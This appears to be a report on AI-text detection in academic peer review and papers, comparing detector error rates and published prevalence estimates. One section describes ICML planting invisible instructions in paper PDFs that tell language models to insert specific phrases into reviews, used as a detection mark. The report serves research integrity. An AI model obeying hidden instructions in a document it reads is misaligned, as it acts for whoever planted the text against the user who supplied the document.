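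| Detector | AI-generated, basic prompt | AI-generated, elaborate prompt | AI-expanded | AI-polished | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0 | 99.3 | 92.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPTZero | 96.0 | 95.8 | 89.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0 | 40.9 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Binoculars | 21.6 | 22.3 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Pangram separates fully AI-generated reviews from human-written ones very well. It caught 98.3% of the AI-generated reviews overall and flagged no human ones. The open-source detectors are much weaker. Fast-DetectGPT caught every AI-generated review in the easier set but only about 70% in the harder one.

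Pangram did badly at recognising mixed authorship. It labelled 92.6% of AI-expanded reviews "AI" and only 5.8% "Mixed", although a person had supplied the main points. An "AI" label therefore cannot show that the reviewer had no opinion of the paper. The writer Freddie deBoer reports a similar problem with other kinds of text in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*. He spliced human and AI writing together in dozens of trials, and Pangram always returned either 100% human or 100% AI.

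For conferences that allow polishing, the 3.1% of AI-polished reviews that Pangram labelled "AI" matter most, because these reviewers had followed the rules. Saha and colleagues checked these reviews by hand and confirmed that the models had added no new technical content. The rate depended heavily on the polishing model. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5, 5.3% of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5% of those polished by Alibaba's Qwen 3.

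Real polishing is often less careful than in this test. When the researchers attached the paper to the request, or left out the instruction to keep the content, the models often added remarks that the reviewer never made. Pangram labelled around 20% of such reviews "AI". These labels are harder to call mistakes, because some of the criticism came from the model, even if the reviewer only wanted better English.

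Grammarly, a writing assistant that corrects text as people type, caused less trouble. When the researchers accepted all of its suggestions on 100 human reviews, Pangram labelled 89 "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI". But 100 reviews are too few to rule out a low rate of "AI" labels. If the true rate were 2%, a sample of this size would still contain none 13% of the time.

A conference that bans all AI use also wants to catch reviews that were only polished with AI. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "Human", so it would miss most of these violations. GPTZero labelled only 10.5% of them "Human", but it also wrongly labelled 1% of the human reviews "AI", which would mean 750 false accusations in 75,000 human reviews.

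Saha and colleagues also tried using information a conference has about its reviews. When they gave the predictability detectors parts of the reviewed paper, Fast-DetectGPT caught slightly more AI text, but its error rate on polished reviews rose from 4.6% to 9.5%. Comparing each review with 45 AI-generated reviews of the same paper falsely flagged at least 4% of polished reviews and 2% of human ones.

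They trained a classifier on their own reviews. It beat Pangram, flagging only 1.4% of polished reviews, but only when the test reviews came from models included in its training data. When they left Qwen out of the training data, the classifier flagged 11.5% of Qwen-polished reviews. Conferences cannot know in advance which models their reviewers will use, so an error rate measured on last year's models may not hold this year.

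### Independent tests on other kinds of writing

Pangram and GPTZero might have trained on the old human reviews that Saha and colleagues used, which would make the detectors look more accurate on human text than they are. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested both detectors on other texts. It collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including novels, news articles, résumés and restaurant reviews, and had four models write a counterpart to each one. With the threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged no human texts and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI texts, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human texts and missed between 0.3% and 2.9% of the AI texts.

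Both detectors were less reliable on very short texts. On human-written passages under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 1.9% for Amazon reviews and 2.5% for restaurant reviews. Peer reviews often consist of several separate answers on a form, and judging a two-sentence answer on its own would be riskier than judging the whole review.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions choose the highest false positive rate they can accept, called a policy cap, and set the detector's threshold to meet it. Under a cap of 0.01%, Pangram missed only about 1% of the texts from most models. But one false flag among 1,992 texts is a rate of 0.05%, so a sample of this size is too small to show whether a detector meets a cap of 0.01%.

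Epoch AI's test included scientific writing and text from newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 495 human passages, a third of which came from scientific papers. Of 297 passages that models wrote from short, plain prompts, Pangram missed none and GPTZero missed two. A third detector, Originality.ai, flagged 19 human passages, 16 of them fiction.

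Even if a detector flags none of the n human texts in a test, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 3/n, the 95% upper limit. For 495 passages, that limit is 0.6%, which could mean 450 false accusations among 75,000 human reviews. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 human texts with no false positives. Emi reports a rate of 1 in 10,000 from Pangram's own tests, and eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* discusses a claim of 1 in 24,000 for a newer version. The independent tests are consistent with both figures but too small to confirm either.

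All of these tests also used human text from before ChatGPT, because researchers can be sure that people wrote it. Human writing may have changed since then, as speech on podcasts has, and The Week's *Pangram* (2026) describes authors changing their writing because of the detector. To measure the false positive rate on current human writing, researchers would need new text that they had watched people write.

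### How many of the flags are wrong

An error rate is how often a detector misclassifies texts of known origin, but a conference organiser has to judge a flagged review without knowing whether AI wrote it. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026), a newsletter post about a dispute over a prize-winning short story, discusses what a tool's accuracy means for its output on one particular text. The probability that a flagged text was written by AI depends on how common AI-written and human-written texts are.

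The table applies Pangram's rates from Saha and colleagues to a hypothetical conference that lets reviewers polish their text with a model but not have a model write it. The conference has 75,000 reviews, roughly the number at NeurIPS in 2025. The table shows two possible mixtures of AI-polished and AI-written reviews, and assumes that people wrote all the other reviews without help and that Pangram flags none of those.

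| | 20% polished, 20% generated | 50% polished, 5% generated |
|---|---|---|
| AI-polished reviews | 15,000 | 37,500 |
| Of these, labelled "AI" (3.1%) | 465 | 1,163 |
| AI-generated reviews | 15,000 | 3,750 |
| Of these, labelled "AI" (98.3%) | 14,745 | 3,686 |
| All "AI" labels | 15,210 | 4,849 |
| Share of "AI" labels that are wrong | 3.1% | 24.0% |

Both columns use the same detector, but in the second it wrongly flags 1,163 reviewers who followed the rules, and nearly one flag in four is a mistake. Pangram is about 32 times as likely to flag a generated review as a polished one (98.3 ÷ 3.1). The odds that a flag is right are therefore 32 to 1 if the two kinds are equally common, but 3.2 to 1 if polished reviews are ten times as common.

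The share of wrong flags also depends heavily on the polishing model. If everyone in the second column had used GPT-5, which has a false positive rate of 0.5%, about 5% of the flags would be wrong. If they had used Qwen, with a rate of 5.5%, 36% would be wrong. Conferences rarely know which models their reviewers used or how many only polished their text, so they cannot calculate this share for their own reviews.

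Suppose 20% of reviews are AI-polished, 10% are AI-expanded and 10% are AI-generated, and the rules allow polishing but not expansion. Pangram would label 465 polished, 6,945 expanded and about 7,370 generated reviews "AI". About 3% of these flags would be false accusations, but only half of the flagged reviews would have content that came entirely from a model. Using the flags to count reviewers who handed their judgement over to a model would therefore give twice the true number.

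### Why a whole paper is safer to judge than a review

The reviews that Saha and colleagues tested were about 350 words long, so Pangram usually classified each one in a single step. It splits a longer text into windows and classifies each window separately. NeurIPS (2026) used this procedure to check its position papers, which argue for a view about the field and had to be written largely by people. By default, a window has 250 to 350 words, and Pangram flags it when the estimated probability of AI text exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags.

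A text can score 100% even if a person wrote some of it, because a window can be flagged when only part of it is AI text. The organisers therefore tried smaller windows. Ten papers they generated with ChatGPT scored 100% on average with the default windows, 91% with windows of about 100 words and 62% with windows of about 50. They chose 100 words, which reduced the share of real submissions scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. Pangram scores from two reports are therefore hard to compare unless both give the window size.

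Judging many windows helps because a conference can require most of them to be flagged. Suppose an author wrote a 9,000-word paper and had a model polish it. The paper has 30 windows of 300 words, each with a 3.1% chance of a false flag. If false flags in different windows are independent, the chance that at least half of the windows are flagged is below one in a hundred trillion. The chance that at least one is flagged is 61%, so a rule that punished authors for a single flagged window would wrongly punish most people who submitted such papers.

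Errors in the same paper are probably not independent, because the windows share an author and often a polishing model. At the extreme, Pangram would flag every window of 3.1% of the polished papers and no windows of the others. A conference would then wrongly accuse 31 of every 1,000 authors who only polished their papers, whatever score it required. Saha and colleagues note that their short reviews don't show how strongly such errors cluster.

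A high cutoff still protects authors if false flags cluster moderately in some authors' papers. Suppose 5% of authors write in a way that leads Pangram to flag half of their polished windows, and false flags are rare for everyone else. At a cutoff of 50% of the windows, a conference would wrongly accuse 2.9% of all authors who polished their papers. At 90%, it would wrongly accuse about one in five million, if the flags within each of these papers are otherwise independent. NeurIPS mostly used cutoffs of 80% and 90%, and went down to 50% only when authors had denied using AI or not declared any use.

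In NeurIPS's own checks, Pangram gave none of 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022 a score of 50% or more, which is good evidence that it rarely flags whole papers written without AI. But those papers had not been polished with AI. The organisers also had GPT-5.5 edit ten human passages of about 100 words in various ways, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits. Even with a false positive rate of 3.1%, though, Pangram would flag none of ten polished passages 73% of the time. A better test would have several models polish a few hundred papers from before ChatGPT and count how many score above the cutoff.

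### The hidden mark in ICML's papers

ICML's mark relies on hidden instructions rather than any measurement of style. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. It then added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, for language models to include both phrases in their reviews. The method came from earlier research by Rao and colleagues. An abstract for the Peer Review Congress, a meeting about research on peer review, describes their versions of the mark, including an invented citation, a technical term and a set opening sentence.

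The false positive rate is extremely low because the conference draws the phrases at random. If a human-written review contains five of the 170,000 phrases, the chance that these include both phrases drawn for that paper is (5/170,000) × (4/169,999), or about 1 in 1.4 billion. Across 50,000 such reviews, the chance of at least one false match is about 1 in 29,000. Reviewers who have picked up words from chatbots run almost no extra risk of a false match, since they do not know which phrases the conference drew.

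Agarwal and colleagues calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review among all those by reviewers whom ICML had barred from using AI. This is a family-wise error rate. Pangram's claimed rate of 1 in 10,000 applies to each text separately. A detector with that rate would wrongly flag about 5 of 50,000 human reviews, and the chance of at least one mistake would be over 99%. ICML also had a person check every match, in case a reviewer had found the instruction and was only mentioning it.

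Checking for the mark misses far more AI-written reviews than a good detector does. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but the phrases reach the conference only if the reviewer submits the model's output largely unchanged. ICML flagged about 1% of all its reviews this way. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of respondents who were under the ban admitted using a model. The two figures are not directly comparable, since some of those reviewers may have used a model only to understand the paper. Still, the absence of the phrases is very weak evidence that a person wrote a review.

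Finding both phrases is strong evidence that a model read the PDF and produced some of the text. It does not show whether the reviewer or the model judged the paper, because the phrases could also appear if a reviewer gave a model the paper and had it expand their own notes. That distinction did not matter for reviewers whom ICML had barred from using models at all. ICML's more permissive rule let reviewers give papers to a model and use it to polish their text, so a review that followed this rule could have contained both phrases.

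The mark also becomes less effective once reviewers know about it, and at ICML the method was public for almost the entire review period. NeurIPS also used hidden prompts in 2026, and its organisers told The Transmitter (2026) that they could not discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective.

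## How much AI text is in peer reviews

Published estimates of AI text in peer reviews range from no detectable amount, at the Nature journals up to 2023, to 62.7% of the reviews for ICLR 2027, which appeared in November 2026. Most estimates cover machine-learning conferences. Liang and colleagues estimated the AI share of sentences at four conferences and 15 Nature journals. Shen and Wang counted whole reviews, as did *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*. Emi ran the Pangram detector on every review for ICLR 2026, and Kim and colleagues ran it on a sample from ICML 2026. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which publishes cancer journals, checked its own reviewers' reports. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) ran two open detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on about 510,000 reviews from three conferences and five groups of journals.

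| Venue and year | Source | Method | Unit | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | Liang and colleagues | Word rates, whole collection | Sentences | 10.6% (1.6% in 2023) |
| NeurIPS 2023 | Liang and colleagues | Word rates, whole collection | Sentences | 9.1% (1.9% in 2022) |
| CoRL 2023 | Liang and colleagues | Word rates, whole collection | Sentences | 6.5% (2.4% in 2022) |
| EMNLP 2023 | Liang and colleagues | Word rates, whole collection | Sentences | 16.9% |
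| 15 Nature journals, to 2023 | Liang and colleagues | Word rates, whole collection | Sentences | No significant rise |
| ICLR 2025 | *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* | Word rates, each review | Reviews with an AI share above 15% | 26.65% |
| ICLR 2025 | Shen and Wang | Trained classifier | Reviews labelled AI | 20.0% (7.3% in 2024) |
| *Nature Communications* 2025 | Shen and Wang | Trained classifier | Reviews labelled AI | 12.3% (1.7% in 2024) |
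| AACR journals 2024 | AACR | Pangram | Reviews with AI text | 5% |
| ICLR 2026 | Emi | Pangram | Fully AI-generated reviews | 21% |
| ICLR 2026 | Emi | Pangram | Reviews with any AI involvement | Over 50% |
| ICML 2026, reviewers barred from using AI | Kim and colleagues | Pangram | Reviews not judged human-written | 47.8% |
| ICLR 2026 | Gusev | MELD / GigaCheck | Flagged reviews | 44.6% / 16.5% |
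| ICLR 2027 | Gusev | MELD / GigaCheck | Flagged reviews | 62.7% / 16.8% |

### Why figures for the same conference disagree

Estimates of AI use in ICLR 2024 reviews range from about 6% to 16%. Liang and colleagues estimated the AI share at 10.6% of sentences. Shen and Wang labelled 7.3% of 1,818 reviews as AI, and Gusev's detectors flagged 6.1% and 5.8% of 21,934 reviews. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews were AI-assisted.

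Most of this spread could come from whether a study counts reviews or sentences. Shen and Wang trained their classifier on reviews written entirely by a model, and they expect it to miss many reviews with only some AI text. If the 7.3% of reviews it caught were entirely AI-written and of average length, they would contain 7.3% of all sentences, leaving about 3.3 points of the 10.6% in other reviews. If those other reviews were two-fifths AI text, they would make up another 8% of all reviews. The total would then be near 16%, and three of the published figures could all be true of the same set of reviews.

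The 26.65% for ICLR 2025 is harder to reconcile with the other estimates. Shen and Wang found 20.0% for that round, MELD flagged 17.8%, and GigaCheck flagged 15.9%. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* counts a review as AI-assisted if its estimated AI share passes 15%. This includes partly AI-written reviews, but also human-written ones that pass the threshold by chance. The share of AI-assisted reviews almost doubled in a year, and this rise is more trustworthy than the level because such errors should be about equally common in both years.

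Estimates of AI text in peer reviews depend most on how the detector treats AI-polished reviews. Gusev had an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, polish 2,100 old human reviews while keeping every point. MELD flagged 39.5% of the polished reviews, and GigaCheck flagged 7.7%. Of 5,000 reviews that five models wrote from the papers alone, MELD flagged all and GigaCheck flagged 65.6%. MELD's figures therefore include nearly all AI-written reviews and a good part of the polished ones, while GigaCheck's leave out most polished reviews and possibly some generated ones. Across 415,248 reviews from 2023 onwards, both detectors flagged the same 12.2%, MELD alone flagged another 24.9%, and GigaCheck alone flagged another 2.1%.

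Between ICLR 2025 and ICLR 2027, the share of reviews flagged by MELD rose from 17.8% to 44.6% and then 62.7%, while the share flagged by GigaCheck stayed close to 16%. The detectors' test results are inconsistent with the explanation that, by 2027, AI polishing had spread while AI-written reviews had levelled off. If every reviewer had at least polished their text with AI, MELD would flag 62.7% of reviews with about 38% AI-written and 62% polished. GigaCheck should then flag at least 30%, but it flagged 16.8%. If some reviewers used no AI, the AI-written share would have to be larger still, and the mismatch would grow.

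At least one of the detectors must therefore perform differently on the 2027 reviews than on the test texts. MELD may flag too many reviews. Gusev warns that its developers trained it on peer reviews from unnamed sources. If these included the old human reviews that Gusev used to set the threshold, the threshold is too low. Real reviewers may also let a model change more than Luna did in the test. GigaCheck may miss too many reviews, although it caught 99 of 100 by Luna and 99 of 100 by another recent model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. ICLR's change to its review form for 2027 may also matter. GigaCheck's share for ICML 2026, whose reviewers wrote between the two ICLR rounds, was 30.2%. The 62.7% figure should be reported together with the 16.8%.

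### Differences between fields and years

Shen and Wang used the same classifier for every year, so changes in method cannot explain why the share of ICLR reviews it flagged as AI text rose from zero in 2023 to 7.3% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. The rise at *Nature Communications* came about a year later. Liang and colleagues found no AI text in reviews at the Nature journals, which is consistent with this later rise because their data ended before 2024.

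The journal figure is less precise than the ICLR figure. Shen and Wang flagged 50 of 406 reviews from 2025, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 16%. They place the sharpest growth between the third and fourth quarters of 2024 and suggest that OpenAI's release of a stronger free model in May 2024 may have contributed. But they flagged only eight of the journal's reviews from 2024, too few to tell which quarter the rise happened in.

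Gusev's journal samples from 2024 onwards make it less clear that AI text is far more common in machine learning reviews than in those of other sciences. MELD flagged 31.4% of reviews at PLOS, which publishes mostly biology and medicine, and 29.3% at F1000Research and its sister platforms. The shares were 21.3% for the geoscience publisher Copernicus, 16.9% for *BMC Medicine* and 11.5% for the physics publisher SciPost. These are lower than MELD's figures for recent ICLR rounds, but GigaCheck flagged 22.9% at PLOS, more than at any ICLR. The journal figures also pool two or three years of rapid growth, so they probably understate the current level. The AACR's 5% covers 2024 alone.

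*More versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan, Murray and Pierce, 2026), an editorial in the management journal *Organization Science*, found that AI-generated reviews at the journal cover a narrower range of topics, according to Gusev's summary. If the same holds elsewhere, a rising share of AI reviews would change which parts of a paper reviewers discuss, even when each review reads well. The comparison alone cannot show that AI caused the narrowing, because reviewers who have AI write their reviews may also have read less of the paper.

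### Testing the 21% figure

The best-known figure is Emi's count of 15,899 fully AI-generated reviews among the roughly 75,800 for ICLR 2026. Saha and colleagues argue that it probably overstates the share, because Pangram labels as "AI" many reviews that a person contributed to. Their error rates can be used to estimate how much each kind of mistake could affect the count.

Almost none of the 21% can be human reviews mislabelled as AI. Pangram labelled none of the roughly 13,000 ICLR 2022 reviews as fully AI-generated. By the 3/n rule, its error rate on human-written reviews is at most about 0.02%. At that rate, if half of the 2026 reviewers used no AI, Pangram would mislabel fewer than ten of their reviews. This estimate assumes that people still write much as they did in 2022.

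Careful polishing explains a little more of the 21%. If a third of the reviews, or about 25,300, were AI-polished, Pangram would label about 780 of them "AI" at the 3.1% rate that Saha and colleagues measured. Those reviews would account for one of the 21 percentage points. The figure would be 0.2 points if every reviewer had polished with GPT-5, and 1.8 points with Qwen 3.

Careless polishing could account for much more, because Pangram labelled it "AI" around 20% of the time. At that rate, the same 25,300 reviews would produce about 5,050 "AI" labels, or 6.7 percentage points, though not all of these labels would be mistakes.

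The largest uncertainty comes from AI-expanded reviews, 92.6% of which Pangram labelled "AI". After subtracting one point for careful polishing, about 20 points remain for expanded and generated reviews together, and Pangram's labels barely separate the two:

- If no reviewer expanded notes, about 20% of reviews were AI-generated.
- If expansion and generation were equally common, each made up about 10%.
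- If expansion was twice as common, about 7% of reviews were AI-generated and 14% were AI-expanded.

Survey answers from ICML 2026 are weak evidence of how ICLR's reviews split between AI-expanded and AI-generated. Among reviewers whom ICML allowed limited AI help, 22.8% told Kim and colleagues that they had used it to expand notes or bullet points into full text, and 16.2% that they had a model draft an outline or parts of the review. If ICLR's expanded and generated reviews were in the same proportion, about 9% of its reviews would be AI-generated. That may be too low, since reviewers are probably more willing to admit to expanding their own notes than to letting a model write for them. It may also be too high, because drafting an outline is much less than generating a whole review.

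The count may be too low if reviewers disguise AI-generated text. Saha and colleagues passed AI-generated reviews through a commercial tool that rewrites text to escape detectors, and Pangram labelled only 44.6% of them "AI" and 48.2% "Mixed". If one in five reviewers who submitted AI-generated reviews had used such a tool, the 20% in the first case above would become 23%.

The claim that over half of the reviews had some AI involvement is, if anything, too cautious, because Pangram labels about three-quarters of carefully polished reviews "Human" and so misses most light use. Subtracting the 21% leaves at least 29% of reviews in the middle group, which Pangram labeled AI-edited to some degree. In the tests by Saha and colleagues, only 22% of carefully polished reviews were labeled "Mixed". At that rate, even if every remaining ICLR reviewer had carefully polished their review with AI, the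 middle group would contain only about 18% of all reviews. Unless Emi's five categories are more sensitive than the three that Saha and colleagues used, many ICLR reviewers must have let a model change more than the wording.

The 21% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of reviews that a model wrote, with or without a reviewer's notes. It is also close to an upper limit on the share of reviewers who left their judgement to a model, and the true share could be less than half of 21%.

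### Three measures of the same reviewers at ICML 2026

ICML 2026 barred about 63% of its reviewers from using AI at all. Kim and colleagues report three measures of how often these reviewers did so anyway. The hidden mark flagged around 1.5% of their roughly 53,000 reviews. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) said they had used a model. Pangram classified 47.8% of a sample of reviews under the ban as AI or mixed, and the other 52.2% as human-written (95% interval 45.9% to 58.4%).

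The mark misses reviewers who paste in their own draft for polishing, ask only for an explanation of the paper, or rewrite the model's answer. Among ICML's other reviewers, who were allowed limited AI help, 91.5% of survey respondents reported using a model, but the same test flagged only 2.9% of the group's reviews.

These two numbers allow a rough correction. If the mark had caught the same fraction of AI users in both groups, the 1.5% under the ban would correspond to 1.5 ÷ 2.9 × 91.5, or about 47% of reviewers. This is close to Pangram's 47.8%, but the assumption is doubtful. Reviewers who break a rule have reason to read the model's text closely and remove odd phrases, which would make the real share higher than 47%. But they may also be more likely than permitted users to have a model write the whole review, which the mark catches more easily, and this would make the real share lower.

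The survey covers kinds of use that leave no trace in the text, but it depends on who answered and how honestly. About 7% of ICML's reviewers took part. The organisers left out the reviewers they had already caught, who were 1% to 2% of the total. Reviewers who had won the conference's top award made up 41% of respondents, compared with 25% of all reviewers, but reweighting for this raised the estimate only from 22.5% to 23.3%. Another 124 respondents said they did not know which rule applied to them, and some may have preferred not to say. Reweighting cannot correct for rule-breakers who ignored the survey or denied using AI.

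Pangram analyzes only the submitted text, so it cannot detect that a reviewer asked a model to explain a proof and then wrote the review unaided. It also labels most carefully polished reviews "Human". In the group allowed limited help, it judged 37.0% of reviews human-written, although only 8.5% of respondents said they had used no AI, so at least 28% of reviews probably came from people who had used a model in ways Pangram did not detect. Pangram's results also don't show how serious a violation was, because the 47.8% combines reviews that a model wrote with reviews whose English a model improved.

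The survey and Pangram estimates cannot both be close to the truth. If 22.5% of the barred reviewers had used AI and Pangram had caught all their reviews, it would also have had to mislabel a third of the human-written reviews to reach 47.8%. In tests on text of known origin, it mislabelled almost no human writing. The survey figure is a share of people and the Pangram figure is a share of reviews, which could explain some of the gap, but this would matter only if the reviewers who broke the ban wrote far more reviews than the rest. It is more likely that reviewers underreported their AI use in the survey.

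ICML's random assignment gives a further reason to trust the detector. In one part of the experiment, the organisers randomly assigned one of two rules to reviewers who were willing to work under either. Pangram judged 48.2% of reviews human-written in the group barred from using AI and 35.4% in the group allowed limited help. Unusual writing habits or a first language other than English can't account for this difference, because the groups were chosen at random. The ban evidently changed how Pangram classified about 13 in every 100 reviews, but roughly half of the reviews written under it still showed signs of AI.

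The gap was larger when reviews were grouped by the reviewers' own preferences. Pangram labelled 59.0% of reviews human-written among reviewers who had asked to work without AI and 29.0% among those who had asked to use it. It labelled the rest AI or mixed. The year before, when ICML forbade AI for all reviewers, MELD flagged 35.5% of the reviews of accepted papers and GigaCheck flagged 16.6%.

### Who uses AI, and when

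Evidence on when reviewers use AI repeatedly points to workload and time pressure. Liang and colleagues found a small but consistent increase in the share of AI text in reviews submitted in the last three days before the deadline. The share was also higher in reviews with self-rated confidence of 2 or lower out of 5, and in those by reviewers who replied less often to the papers' authors. It was lower in reviews containing "et al.", which the researchers used as a sign that the reviewer had cited other work.

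None of these associations shows what caused what. Having too many papers to review might lead a reviewer to start late, feel unsure, skip the discussion and use a chatbot. Low confidence could also lead to AI use, if a reviewer asks a model to explain a paper outside their field. Liang and colleagues suggest that AI use could also lower confidence, since reviewers may feel less sure of text they did not write. Their data come from the first year after ChatGPT's release, when far fewer reviewers used it, and habits may have changed since.

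ICML reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or borderline use of AI blamed their workload and uncertainty about what help was acceptable. Of the reviewers who had used a model, 76.3% said it reduced the time they spent, while 12.5% said it increased it. Reviewers for ICLR 2026 had two weeks to review an average of five papers each, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025), which summarises a report in *Nature*. A senior programme chair described that load as much higher than in the past.

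Among ICML reviewers who had not used AI and explained why, the most common reason was the conference's policy (61.7%). Reviewers also cited protecting their independent judgement (22.2%), distrust of the models (21.5%) and having no need for them (12.2%). If these answers are sincere, looser rules would probably raise the share of AI text in reviews, because some reviewers who now abstain would start using AI. The differences between the randomised groups were in that direction.

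Area chairs use AI about as much as reviewers do, although researchers have paid them less attention. Of the 160 who answered the ICML survey, 46.9% had used a model for their duties. The organisers had given them no specific guidance on AI use. Of the 72 who described what they did, 47.2% polished their writing and 45.8% had the model combine the reviewers' views. A model can therefore summarise reviews that other models helped to write, which a count of AI text in reviews does not measure.

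Surveys outside machine learning also report widespread use. Shen and Wang cite a *Nature* article about a survey of 1,600 academics, more than half of whom had used AI tools while reviewing manuscripts. In a 2025 survey of physical scientists by IOP Publishing, which runs physics journals, the share was 32%. Both shares are far above the 12.3% of *Nature Communications* reviews that Shen and Wang flagged for 2025. But these surveys count people who have ever used AI, while detectors count reviews. If 100 reviewers each wrote four reviews and half of them used AI for one, a survey would find that 50% had used it, but only 50 of the 400 reviews, or 12.5%, would involve AI.

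## How much AI text is in papers, and what it says about them

Published estimates vary even more for papers than for reviews. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports AI text in 2.7% of 7,251 open-access medical articles, while Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025 had some help from a language model. Both figures can be right. The 2.7% figure covers articles from January 2022 onwards, including a year when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and counts only articles that a detector flagged. The 89% figure covers one recent month and includes papers in which a model only reworded a paragraph.

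### Growth by field and year

Computer scientists took up AI writing early. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, applied the mixture method to 1,121,912 preprints and published papers from January 2020 to September 2024. They estimated that in September 2024, AI had modified 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts and 18.0% in electrical engineering, compared with 7.7% in mathematics and 8.9% in 15 Nature journals. The method gave between 2.4% and 3.4% for November 2022, before authors had ChatGPT. Subtracting that baseline leaves real growth of roughly 20 points in computer science and 5 each in mathematics and the Nature journals.

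AI text has since become more common in other fields. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, trained detectors for text full of formulas and ran one on arXiv papers with proofs. It flagged almost no mathematics from before 2023, but 23.1% of prose passages and 17.6% of proofs from August 2026. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, present the detector that Gusev ran on reviews and apply it to 5.7 million sections of arXiv papers from all fields. They set the threshold so that it flagged about 1% of sections from 2016 to 2022. It flagged 4.1% of sections from 2023 and 25.4% from January to July 2026. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) used excess vocabulary to estimate that 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025 were AI-modified.

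In biomedicine, the figures differ greatly by country. Kobak and colleagues' lower bound for 2024 abstracts was 13.5% overall, but about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. For full papers from 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 28% for the United Kingdom and 85% for South Korea. Authors who write in a second language have more to gain from a model's help with English. Kobak and colleagues also suggest that native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting a model's odd words, which would hide some of their AI use.

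The cancer publisher AACR has unusually clean data because it checked submissions as well as published papers. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, reports that a detector flagged AI text in 23% of the abstracts AACR's ten journals received in 2024, compared with 0.22% of abstracts from 2021 to the third quarter of 2022.

| Papers | Source | What the share counts | AI share |
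|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science on arXiv, September 2024 | Liang and colleagues | Sentences in abstracts | 22.5% |
| Mathematics on arXiv, September 2024 | Liang and colleagues | Sentences in abstracts | 7.7% |
| 15 Nature journals, September 2024 | Liang and colleagues | Sentences in abstracts | 8.9% |
| PubMed, 2024 | Kobak and colleagues | Abstracts, lower bound | 13.5% |
| Submissions to AACR journals, 2024 | Evanko and Di Natale | Abstracts with AI text | 23% |
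| Biomedical papers, December 2025 | Holzwarth and colleagues | Abstracts with any AI help | 68% |
| Biomedical papers, December 2025 | Holzwarth and colleagues | Full papers with any AI help | 89% |
| All arXiv fields, January to July 2026 | Li and colleagues | Flagged sections | 25.4% |
| Mathematics on arXiv, August 2026 | Huang and colleagues | Flagged prose passages | 23.1% |

Most biomedical papers now contain some AI text, but models have worked on much less than 89% of the text. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that AI had been used on 40% of random 255-word passages from full papers in December 2025. The share was 68% for passages from discussion sections and 32% for those from methods sections. Sections of submissions to the AACR differed in a similar way, with AI text in 23% of abstracts but 10% of methods sections. Studies that examine only abstracts therefore overstate how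 much of a paper's technical content comes from a model, and understate how many papers contain AI text somewhere.

It is less clear what authors use the models for. MELD also predicts the task behind a flagged text, and it assigned most flagged arXiv sections to polishing or paraphrasing and fewer than 2% to generation from scratch. Huang and colleagues' detector, which separates polished from generated passages, gave nearly the opposite result. It labelled up to 31.1% of recent arXiv passages in a month as AI-generated, but never more than 1.1% as AI-polished. In tests, it had recognised most polished prose and mistaken almost none of it for generated text. Many authors probably do something between polishing and generation, such as giving a model their results and having it write the paragraph. MELD may classify that as paraphrasing and Huang and colleagues' detector as generation.

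Author disclosures undercount AI use because most authors who use it don't report it. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use to the AACR, although it requires disclosure. Only 15 of the 7,251 medical articles included a disclosure that a model had helped with the writing. The detector flagged six of these, so it either missed the other nine or gave too little weight to light use. Those six made up 3.1% of the 195 articles it flagged.

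### Why machine-learning reviews contain more AI text than the papers

Pangram labelled 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews fully AI-generated, but Emi found that only 9% of the submitted papers were more than half AI text. He classed 61% as mostly human-written, which leaves about 30% in between.

Part of the difference arises because both figures count whole texts rather than sentences. If every author had a model write 30% of their paper, no paper would be more than half AI text, but if 30% of reviewers had a model write their whole review, 30% of reviews would be fully AI-generated. A review is short enough to generate in one request, whereas authors usually give a paper to a model in pieces.

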